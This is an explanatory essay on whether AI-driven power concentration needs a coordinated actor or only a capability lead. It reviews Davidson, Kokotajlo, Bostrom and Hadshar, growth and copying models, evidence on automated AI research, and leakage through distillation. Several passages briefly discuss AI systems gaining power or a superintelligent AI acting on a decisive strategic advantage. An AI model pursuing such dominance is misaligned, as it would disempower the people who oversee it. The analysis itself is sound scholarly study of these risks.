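# Does AI Power Concentration Need a Coordinated Actor, or Does a Capability Lead Suffice?

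## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence could let a handful of people, firms or governments overrule everyone else. Researchers call this AI power concentration, and they disagree about what it would require. Some think that whoever has the most capable AI would dominate simply by being ahead, because better AI helps to build still better AI, and then better factories and weapons. Others think such a lead would disappear, as technological leads usually have, unless somebody organised an effort to keep it and shut everyone else out.

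In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else economically, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He left open whether any country would make that effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that year in the comments on the LessWrong version that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a big enough head start in the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. He said a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be, provided the rest of the world did not attack the leader or impose a very strong embargo on it.

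With that proviso, Kokotajlo's claim is also partly about coordination, because he supposes that the leader's opponents fail to coordinate or do so too late.

### Lead, power and advantage

A capability lead is how far one developer's or country's AI is ahead of another's. The leader is the company, country or bloc with the most capable AI, and the followers are those behind it. One can measure the lead as a ratio of capability or as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The same lead in time can correspond to very different capability ratios. In the LessWrong exchange, Davidson guessed that in a very fast run of AI-driven AI research, six months might correspond to a millionfold gap in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). He likened that to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster.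 When progress is slow, a six-month lead corresponds to a much smaller capability gap.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Power is concentrated when a very small number of actors can do this against everyone else's resistance. Stead and Hobbs call the concentration extreme only if the powerful also severely disempower a majority of people, in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They count a growing capability lead as only one of several ways to acquire such power. An actor might instead seize AI systems that somebody else built, or control the chips. A developer might even sell its AI to anyone who wants it and still keep almost all of the gains. So concentration does not strictly require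 one party to have better AI than the rest.

A lead also doesn't guarantee power. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. His example concerns economic size rather than AI, but it also applies to any lead that works by making a country richer. Davidson granted that his essay should have dealt with this, and answered that a large enough technological advantage might eventually remove the threat. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to one chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) notes that all the copies of an AI program together could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties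 control the copies.

An actor has what the philosopher Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it, and the usual illustration is the American nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb and could in theory have used it to set up an unchallengeable world government, but did not.

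The illustration is open to question. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one commenter doubted that the advantage was ever decisive, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Another attributed the restraint to risk, since a government would probably decline even odds of hegemony or destruction. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI more likely than a human group to act on such an advantage. If he is right, having the advantage may be more likely to lead to using it in future than it was in 1945.

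### Whose coordination

A coordinated actor is a firm, government, bloc or small group whose parts act on one plan, even when some of them lose by it. The last condition is hard to meet. American companies that sell AI services and robots abroad benefit themselves and raise American output. Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that the government would have to block many of those sales to stop the technology from spreading, hurting the firms whose lead it wanted to protect. He adds that the United States is not currently coordinated in this way.

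That is coordination inside the leader, and it is what Davidson means when he says a lead is not enough. People also use the word for coordination among rival leaders, meaning firms or countries near the front that might pool their efforts or agree on terms. This second kind can concentrate power or spread it. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that American companies would merge their computing power into one project to beat China, with fine print that hands control to the most advanced company. An agreement to share the proceeds of AI would leave the parties more equal than a race would.

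Coordination among the followers works against concentration. Davidson gives a simplified case in which every country gets the same AI at once and bigger economies grow faster. In this case, a United States with 25% of world output cannot outgrow the other 75% if those countries trade with one another as a bloc. Companies could resist too. In the LessWrong exchange, Davidson suggested that ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with whoever came second. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around a supplier that refused.

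The claim that a lead suffices can mean either that the leader need not organise itself or that the followers will not organise in time. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other.

These writers also differ on who would gain the power. Davidson's main case is a country, the United States or China. He also considers a trading bloc (the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output) and a small group that takes over a government in a coup. He thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. Kokotajlo begins with nations, China or "even maybe Israel", and then says that a company could probably manage it alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor past a threshold turns even a small lead into an insurmountable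 one and so gains a decisive strategic advantage. That actor is usually a superpower, though some of the doctrine's adherents hope for a coalition of democracies. Stead and Hobbs consider a single person, either a head of state or a company chief, who no longer needs generals, officials or a board because loyal AI systems carry out the orders.

The answer can depend on whether the question is about a company or a country. A company, unlike a country, is already a fairly coordinated actor, so the claim that "a company with a big lead could do it" already includes coordination. Davidson asked Kokotajlo why Israel would pull ahead, rather than an Israeli AI company, when the company would trade with some Israeli firms and many more foreign ones. Kokotajlo said he had been imagining close cooperation between the company and the government, but did not think it necessary, because the company might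 outgrow everyone by itself. That reply is about the company, so it does not answer Davidson's point about countries. For Israel as a whole to gain, somebody would still have to tie the company to the state.

### Planned or emergent

Rose Hadshar's working notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, classify scenarios another way, on a two-by-two grid. One axis shows who ends up with the power and runs from humans to AIs. The other shows how they get it and runs from power-seeking to emergent. A cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to hollow out a democracy and then seize power over the rest of the world is an example of human power-seeking. For the emergent end, Hadshar imagines that AI able to persuade almost anyone of anything arrives before any defence against it, and competing actors deploy it because they fail to agree not to. This could happen within a few months,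 so emergent concentration isn't necessarily slow.

She places a scenario on the power-seeking route if one should picture "some actor consciously trying to bring power concentration about", and on the emergent route if the system as a whole produces the concentration without anyone planning it. She expects most real cases to contain some of both and sees little use in distinguishing them strictly.

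A commenter went further and doubted that the two ends differ in kind. He argued that any system that survives has to gain control over its future and in that sense seeks power, and that what looks emergent is just an actor working more slowly. Hadshar conceded that her wording was woolly but kept the distinction. Her two examples are a good reason to keep it, since only the slow one has a plan behind it. The commenter's wide sense of "seeking power" also covers every firm that tries to stay in business, so the term distinguishes little.

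Her axis concerns intention, which is separate from coordination. A company may run every department on one plan whose only goal is profit, and become dominant without anyone intending it. By her test, that outcome leans emergent, even though it required a coordinated actor. Conversely, a clique may want to rule the world but be unable to make its own country's exporters obey. Davidson argues that both intention and coordination are needed, at least when the unit is a country.

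Hadshar also distinguishes power concentration from a "power shift," in which humans lose power to many AI systems, none of which dominates the others. She says she has no strong view on which is likelier.

### Where the argument began

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which makes tools that improve one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. (Davidson would later require a country to hold back its improvements in the same way.) Hanson then compared UberTool with a real team, Douglas Engelbart's, which set out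 in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when early wins make later ones easier (cumulative advantage) or when a design depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks, mutual dependence among firms and antitrust action narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and used the term "Local vs. Global Takeoff" for the question of whether one project speeds up or the whole economy does. He added two factors, binding agreements to share the proceeds and "recursivity",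 the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He gave the most weight to recursivity and cumulative advantage, because an AI that redesigns itself has far more of both than Engelbart's team had.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) framed this as a question about the gap between projects. According to Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the others is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the lead bigger. Past technology races had leads of a few months to a few years. If progress accelerates, a project that starts slightly behind may still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence. Bostrom then asked whether the winner would form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, powerful enough to solve every large problem that now requires countries to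 cooperate. He also distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, who may be far fewer.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the opposing case alongside that summary. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because they are worth most when many people use them, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this gradual scenario as one in which political and economic competition among many parties decides the outcome, with "no real locus of control".

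Kokotajlo had disputed that inference well before his exchange with Davidson. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from historical analogies that one project might win even if AI improves without sudden jumps. In 2025 he referred Davidson back to the post's section on leaks and spies.

### The steps from a lead to concentrated power

Several steps separate being ahead in AI from holding power over everyone else, and whether they require a coordinated actor may vary from one step to the next.

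1. The lead grows. If AI speeds up both AI research and economic growth, the gap may widen without anyone planning it.
2. The lead resists copying. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, publication, copying, hiring or theft, normally helps followers to catch up. This is where Davidson and Kokotajlo part.
3. The leader turns better AI into production and force. For that it needs factories, minerals and machines, most of which belong to somebody else at the start.
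4. Others fail to stop it, whether they are rival firms, regulators, or states that arm or ally against it.
5. A few people command the result. A United States that had outgrown the world would still have hundreds of millions of citizens, and power would be concentrated only if a handful of them controlled the government or the firm that ran the AI.

The steps can come in a different order. Kokotajlo expects a leader to use its first months ahead to slow its rivals, by sabotage or political manoeuvring, while its own industrial growth has barely begun. Davidson thought a leader that could hold others back for years would have a massive advantage, and he called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

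## How an early lead can grow by itself

Most economies have lately grown exponentially, at a roughly steady percentage rate that doubles their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead, but the ratio of their outputs doesn't change. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and it would still do so after a century of growth at the same rate.

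In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that people do, a country can spend part of its output on making more labour. The extra labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour. He therefore expects growth to become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. If every country grew from its own output alone, the larger economy would grow faster, and the gap would widen without anyone planning it.

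He draws his curves with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at size 2 and the follower starts at size 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
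| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation makes the leader infinitely large at time 50, so it must stop describing reality before then. The follower is always exactly 50 time units behind, however large the leader gets. It reaches size 2, where the leader began, at time 50, and size 4 at time 75, whereas the leader reached size 4 at time 25.

The leader's ratio lead has grown from 2 to 51, while its clock-time lead is unchanged. Under exponential growth, both would stay fixed. The ratio measures how lopsided a contest between the two would be at a given moment, and the clock-time lead measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. If the leader's growth stops at some limit of technology, the follower reaches the same limit 50 time units later and the ratio falls to one.

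Davidson accepts that a lead in output could be temporary in this way. He suggests that the leader could make it permanent by taking the solar system's resources while still ahead, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But somebody would have to decide to do that, and other countries would have to let it happen.

An early lead can widen even if growth does not head towards infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper by Toby Ord, describes growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. One example is a system whose capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A times the logarithm of A. Its proportional growth rate rises with A, so a leader would widen its ratio over a follower on the same path. Ord also shows that reaching a vertical asymptote requires the time for one round of improvement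 to shrink towards zero. If building and testing each new AI system takes some minimum time, the superexponential period probably ends once developers reach that minimum. He still expects AI that improves AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Hoarded ideas and shared ones

In Davidson's equation, each economy has its own source of growth, but in the model Kokotajlo proposed in 2019, competitors can learn from one another. Several projects look for new ideas and decide whether to publish or hoard each one they find. A project can use all public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore adds ideas to its hoard faster than the second-best project does, and its lead grows even though the other projects together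 discover more ideas.

Kokotajlo then argued from history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology projects quite often have leads of that length. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI improves gradually.

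He later found a mistake in this and described it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead counted in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in clock time. Suppose a follower is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year, so it is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas amount to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

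Kokotajlo imagines two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens in Davidson's equation, and if every project hoards everything. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars. If the leading project produces only 10% of its new ideas and takes the rest from public research, its distance ahead still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through an AI transition would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

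Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough to dominate if it lasted, and that such leads are reasonably common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that a model built that way would probably be better than his. In that case his correction would weaken the original argument less, because the leader would still be at least as many ideas ahead as before, though it would have less time to use them.

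Whether an early lead grows by itself depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unpublished work. When thousands of people in many places do the research, much of the progress comes from public work. If the leader's private AI systems come to do most of the research, the share from outside falls, and the lead is more likely to grow.

A company can decide to hoard its advances just to protect its products, so a single firm can widen the gap without any plan to concentrate power. For a country to hoard in the same way, many firms would have to keep their advances secret at once.

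Kokotajlo also considered whether the followers might pool their research. He thought this would be harder to organise than an embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as another project, so one project would still win. This is consistent with his claim that a single project could win, but the coalition would have won by coordinating.

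### The trade objection

The equation also leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so Davidson argues that the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. In his example, the United States has 25% of world output and the same AI as everyone else, so the other countries together start three times as large. If they trade only with one another, the equation that seemed to favour the leader favours them instead. With k at 0.01 and American output starting at 1, they are 21 times as large as the United States after 30 time units.

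A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow everyone else. With that share, it could stop trading with the others and still pull away. Ending trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a break so abrupt that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, which puts it in a strong position to bargain for trade terms that preserve its advantage. It could also withdraw gradually and accept slower growth for a while. Davidson thinks this might seem a small sacrifice for dominance if economies were doubling every year or even every week.

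Davidson finds it quite plausible that the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. He says Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar increase would bring the United States to about 70%. This figure makes sense if the increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73% of the total. The American share itself cannot grow eightfold, because it is already 25%. Britain is also only one precedent, and it began with a much smaller share of the world economy. Davidson says the same could happen to China if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

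The United States and its allies wouldn't need to grow first, because they already produce more than half of world output. But they would have to stay together. Davidson gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may choose not to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a single country's government could prevent a breakaway. These answers are plausible, but each relies on somebody holding the bloc or country together.

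The trade objection therefore narrows the claim that a capability lead suffices. A country whose AI lead raised its share of world output above half would be large enough to keep pulling ahead. Davidson thinks a country is more likely to reach that share if it also stops others from developing AI close to its own, which takes deliberate effort.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All of this assumes that AI makes growth accelerate. AI research is the natural place to look for early signs, because a developer can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years to build.

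Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of more than twenty researchers includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson. They describe a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI systems do more of the research, providing a bigger and faster workforce that builds still better systems. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could already run the equivalent of at least millions of these researchers.

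New ideas also get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. The paper expresses this balance as a number, r. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis of past AI progress by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

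These estimates rest on limited data and apply only once AI does all the research. Experiments also need computing power, and researchers don't yet know whether they need proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. A training run can also take three months or more, a minimum delay of the kind that matters in Ord's model.

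According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public tests of AI ability don't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. On Anthropic's own index of research automation, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

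These are large changes in who does the work, though Anthropic is reporting on itself. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that human review of all that code has become the bottleneck, so faster coding speeds up the research only as far as review can keep up.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how strong the feedback is. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee this. They estimate three quantities and multiply them:

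1. How much faster AI software gets more efficient when research effort grows faster. They put this at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year.
2. How much more research a developer gets done when its AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

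For the loop to sustain itself, the product must exceed 1. The second quantity must therefore be above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said a recent model made them four times as productive. Even if that is accurate and AI gave no help in early 2025, the gain is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

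That conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. The threefold figure for software efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate of the initial stage of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough. On the other hand, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, each unit of it yields less and the threshold goes up. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

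Chan and colleagues also judge that the threshold has not been reached and that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Progress at the frontier has not visibly sped up in 2026. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, wrote in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each extra point goes with roughly 17% more training compute. A steady rise in points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in compute, under which the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. The steady pace is some evidence that leads are not already growing by themselves. It isn't strong evidence about 2027, because most of the increase in Anthropic's automated share came within a few months, and models built with that help may not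 be in the index yet.

### From faster research to faster growth

Davidson's argument is about whole economies, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to speed up much even if AI can do all human work. Cunningham and colleagues note one reason for doubt, which is that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more researchers. They add that productivity may not rise fast enough to pay for the next round of AI investment.

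*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Davidson wrote with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, makes the opposing case. In its model, advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. Together, these loops can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, better AI software could help design better computer chips, which would let developers run more AI.

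Current economic data show no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But these firms use AI that helps people with some of their work, while Davidson's prediction is about AI and robots that can replace people in all of it. The survey therefore can't refute his prediction, though it does show how far the economy is from the conditions he assumes.

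A leader's AI could also improve rapidly without similarly rapid growth in its economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI might improve very quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly at messier work. Improvement could also come in spurts. If AI speeds up one part of the research but people still have to do another part at the old pace, overall progress stalls once the slower part becomes the bottleneck.

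Such a leader might never approach half of world output. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that, in a rapid acceleration, small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in "effective capabilities and power over the world". Chan and colleagues write that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations. Neither paper specifies how large the initial gap would have to be.

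## How a lead leaks away and what it takes to stop it

Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly by adopting existing technology. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument, and it is the part of the essay he is least sure about. He doesn't know how fast technology would spread once AI does most of the work, or how much effort it would take to stop the spread.

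### The channels

A leader gives knowledge away when it publishes, and a product announcement can reveal nearly as much as a paper. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that its results improved as it used more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors now knew that the approach worked and what they could expect to gain by spending more on it. By his account, the Chinese developer DeepSeek then made its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Any developer can stop this leak on its own by saying less, but it would give up some of the attention that attracts customers, investors and recruits. It also can't launch a product without revealing that such a product is possible.

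A lead can also leak away when a developer sells access to its model. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives its answers through an application programming interface, or API. The customer never gets the model itself but can save the answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

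The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes an early example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the output of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. However, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power.

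The seller can narrow this channel by checking who its customers are, looking for suspicious patterns in their requests and hiding the model's reasoning. To close it completely, the seller would have to stop selling to anyone it can't vouch for. Companies differ on which customers they refuse. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google have served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export law allowed these sales, and Google says its terms forbid distillation.

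People who change jobs take know-how with them. An employer can pay them to stay, restrict them by contract, or divide the work so that each person knows only part of it, though dividing the work slows research. A government could forbid researchers to work for foreign competitors, but it might then struggle to attract foreign researchers. Neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo estimates how much AI developers lose this way. Davidson mentions that firms such as ASML keep some secrets only in employees' heads, which protects the secrets from hackers but not from competitors who hire those employees.

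Davidson considers spying and hacking hard to prevent, too, but he guesses that they account for a small minority of diffusion and that OpenAI did more to spread o1's methods by selling the model and publishing about it. He allows that spies might matter unusually much in AI. One possible reason is that a thief who copied a model's trained parameters would have the whole model at once. Companies can respond with isolated computers and strict limits on access, and governments can help with counter-intelligence. These measures cost money and get in researchers' way, but they don't require a company to turn away customers. A developer therefore has good reason to pay for them even if it doesn't want to hold other countries back.

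The last channel is physical products. Anyone who buys a robot, phone or chip can take it apart and learn from it, and Davidson thinks keeping every copy out of another country's hands is unrealistic. To do so, a government would have to ban exports and stop buyers in friendly countries from reselling. A manufacturer could instead keep its best machines in its own factories and sell only what they produce, but it would earn nothing from selling the machines.

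### Why competing firms keep selling

Davidson's argument relies mainly on the channels that companies keep open because they earn money from them. He imagines American companies with AI that can do any intellectual work. This AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. So an American company's AI might tell workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation there. After a few generations, much of the new technology would be on foreign soil, where it would be very hard to prevent others from learning about it.

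A company that refused this business would lose it to an American competitor, or perhaps to a Chinese one. If several AI companies competed for German customers, the German firms might keep most of the profits. If the American government banned the sales, the country would give up income now for a larger share of future world output. Davidson doubts that Americans would accept this, especially since the ban would also exclude friendly democracies. He thinks a ban could happen if a small group took over the government and used obedient AI systems to run the economy. He also thinks the United States and its allies might cut off authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on chips.

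A single dominant AI company might block diffusion for its own benefit. Davidson described two cases in his exchange with Kokotajlo. If the company uses its AI to develop robots itself, it has a strong incentive to stop German customers from using the same AI to copy them. If it instead sells AI to other American companies that design the robots and own the patents, a German customer who wants to copy the robots is just another customer, and the government would have to step in to protect the American designers. A monopoly over AI is therefore not enough to stop copying unless the monopolist also owns what others want to copy.

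Davidson's account leaves out one risk of selling that the seller itself bears. A customer may distil the model and become a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* mentions an estimate by US officials that distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. So developers have reason to fight distillation even without a government order. They have much less reason to refuse the German factory, which pays for the AI and builds robots rather than competing models.

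### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo agrees that the leader's companies will sell abroad, but he doubts that this will help followers much, because people reverse-engineer products at human speed. If a country's AI makes technology advance 100 times as fast as before, and foreign engineers still need a year to copy a product, then by the time they finish, the leader will have made as much progress as would once have taken a century. He said the diffusion "might as well not be happening".

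He also expects the leaks to shrink. Once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and a human spy can't get a job among AI systems in a data centre. He thinks it would be much easier for a developer to stop its AI systems from leaking than for an industry to stop thousands of employees. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. Davidson agreed about spying and hacking, but had never thought they accounted for much of the diffusion.

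Davidson asked why AI should speed up inventors more than the people who copy them. Copiers have the same task as the inventor, plus clues such as the product itself or a public demonstration. If the economy grew 100 times as fast, goods would also travel between countries faster and companies would adopt them sooner.

Kokotajlo then realised that he and Davidson had been imagining different followers. He had been comparing a country that has superintelligent AI with countries that rely on people. Davidson had assumed that the United States developed it first, China followed six months later, and European companies used AI from both. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had AI as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

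Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the gap. Kokotajlo thought that German engineers using six-month-old Chinese AI would copy faster than unassisted people but much more slowly than the leader invents. In his *AI 2027* scenario, when software progress is 100 times its normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that can't match the best human researchers. Even if the Germans needed only a month or two to copy a product, it would probably be obsolete by then. Davidson conceded that with a gap this large, Germany might well copy too slowly to catch up. But these numbers come from a scenario, so they only show what would follow if AI improved that fast.

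Davidson still saw two ways for Germany to keep up. In one, the rapid improvement in software runs out, and German companies soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then takes many more years, they can use those years to copy. Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning but expects industrial growth to begin before software progress ends, so the leader would already be far ahead in production when the others get equally good AI.

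The other way is for the Germans to rent the leader's AI. If two American projects were about equally capable, or if many companies resold access to one model, competition could give German firms the best AI available. They could use it for "research and development" that really meant copying American products. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best AI in house, sell the second best, and refuse customers who might use it to catch up. His reply is convincing for a company far ahead of all others, including those in its own country. It is much weaker if two leaders are about level, since each could profit by selling what the other held back. To prevent this, they would have to agree to withhold their best AI, or a government would have to make them.

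### A model of copying

A small model shows how much the speed of copying matters. It is this reference's own illustration, and neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo proposed it. The leader's capability, L, grows at a rate g. The follower does no research of its own. Its capability, F, rises only because it copies, and the further behind it is, the more there is to copy:

growth of F per year = d × (L − F)

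Here d is the speed of copying. If the leader stood still, a d of 2 would close about 86% of the gap within a year. When the leader keeps growing, the follower settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. At that point F also grows at the rate g, so g × F = d × (L − F), which gives

F / L = d / (d + g)

A g of 0.69 means that the leader's capability doubles every year. The last column of the table gives the leader's clock-time lead.

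| Case | g | d | Follower's level | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.69 | 2 | 74% | 22 weeks |
| Only the leader speeds up, tenfold | 6.9 | 2 | 22% | 11 weeks |
| Leader tenfold, copying threefold | 6.9 | 6 | 47% | 6 weeks |
| Both speed up tenfold | 6.9 | 20 | 74% | 2 weeks |

Kokotajlo's human engineers are in the second row, where g rises and d doesn't. Davidson's argument that AI helps copiers as much as inventors corresponds to the last row. German engineers using older Chinese AI would be between those rows. If the leader also stopped most of the leaks, as Kokotajlo expects, d could fall. With g at 6.9 and d down to 0.5, the follower would have only 7% of the leader's capability.

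The follower's lag in weeks shrinks in every case where the leader speeds up, even when the follower's relative position gets much worse. In the second row, someone who looked only at the lag in weeks would conclude that the follower was catching up.

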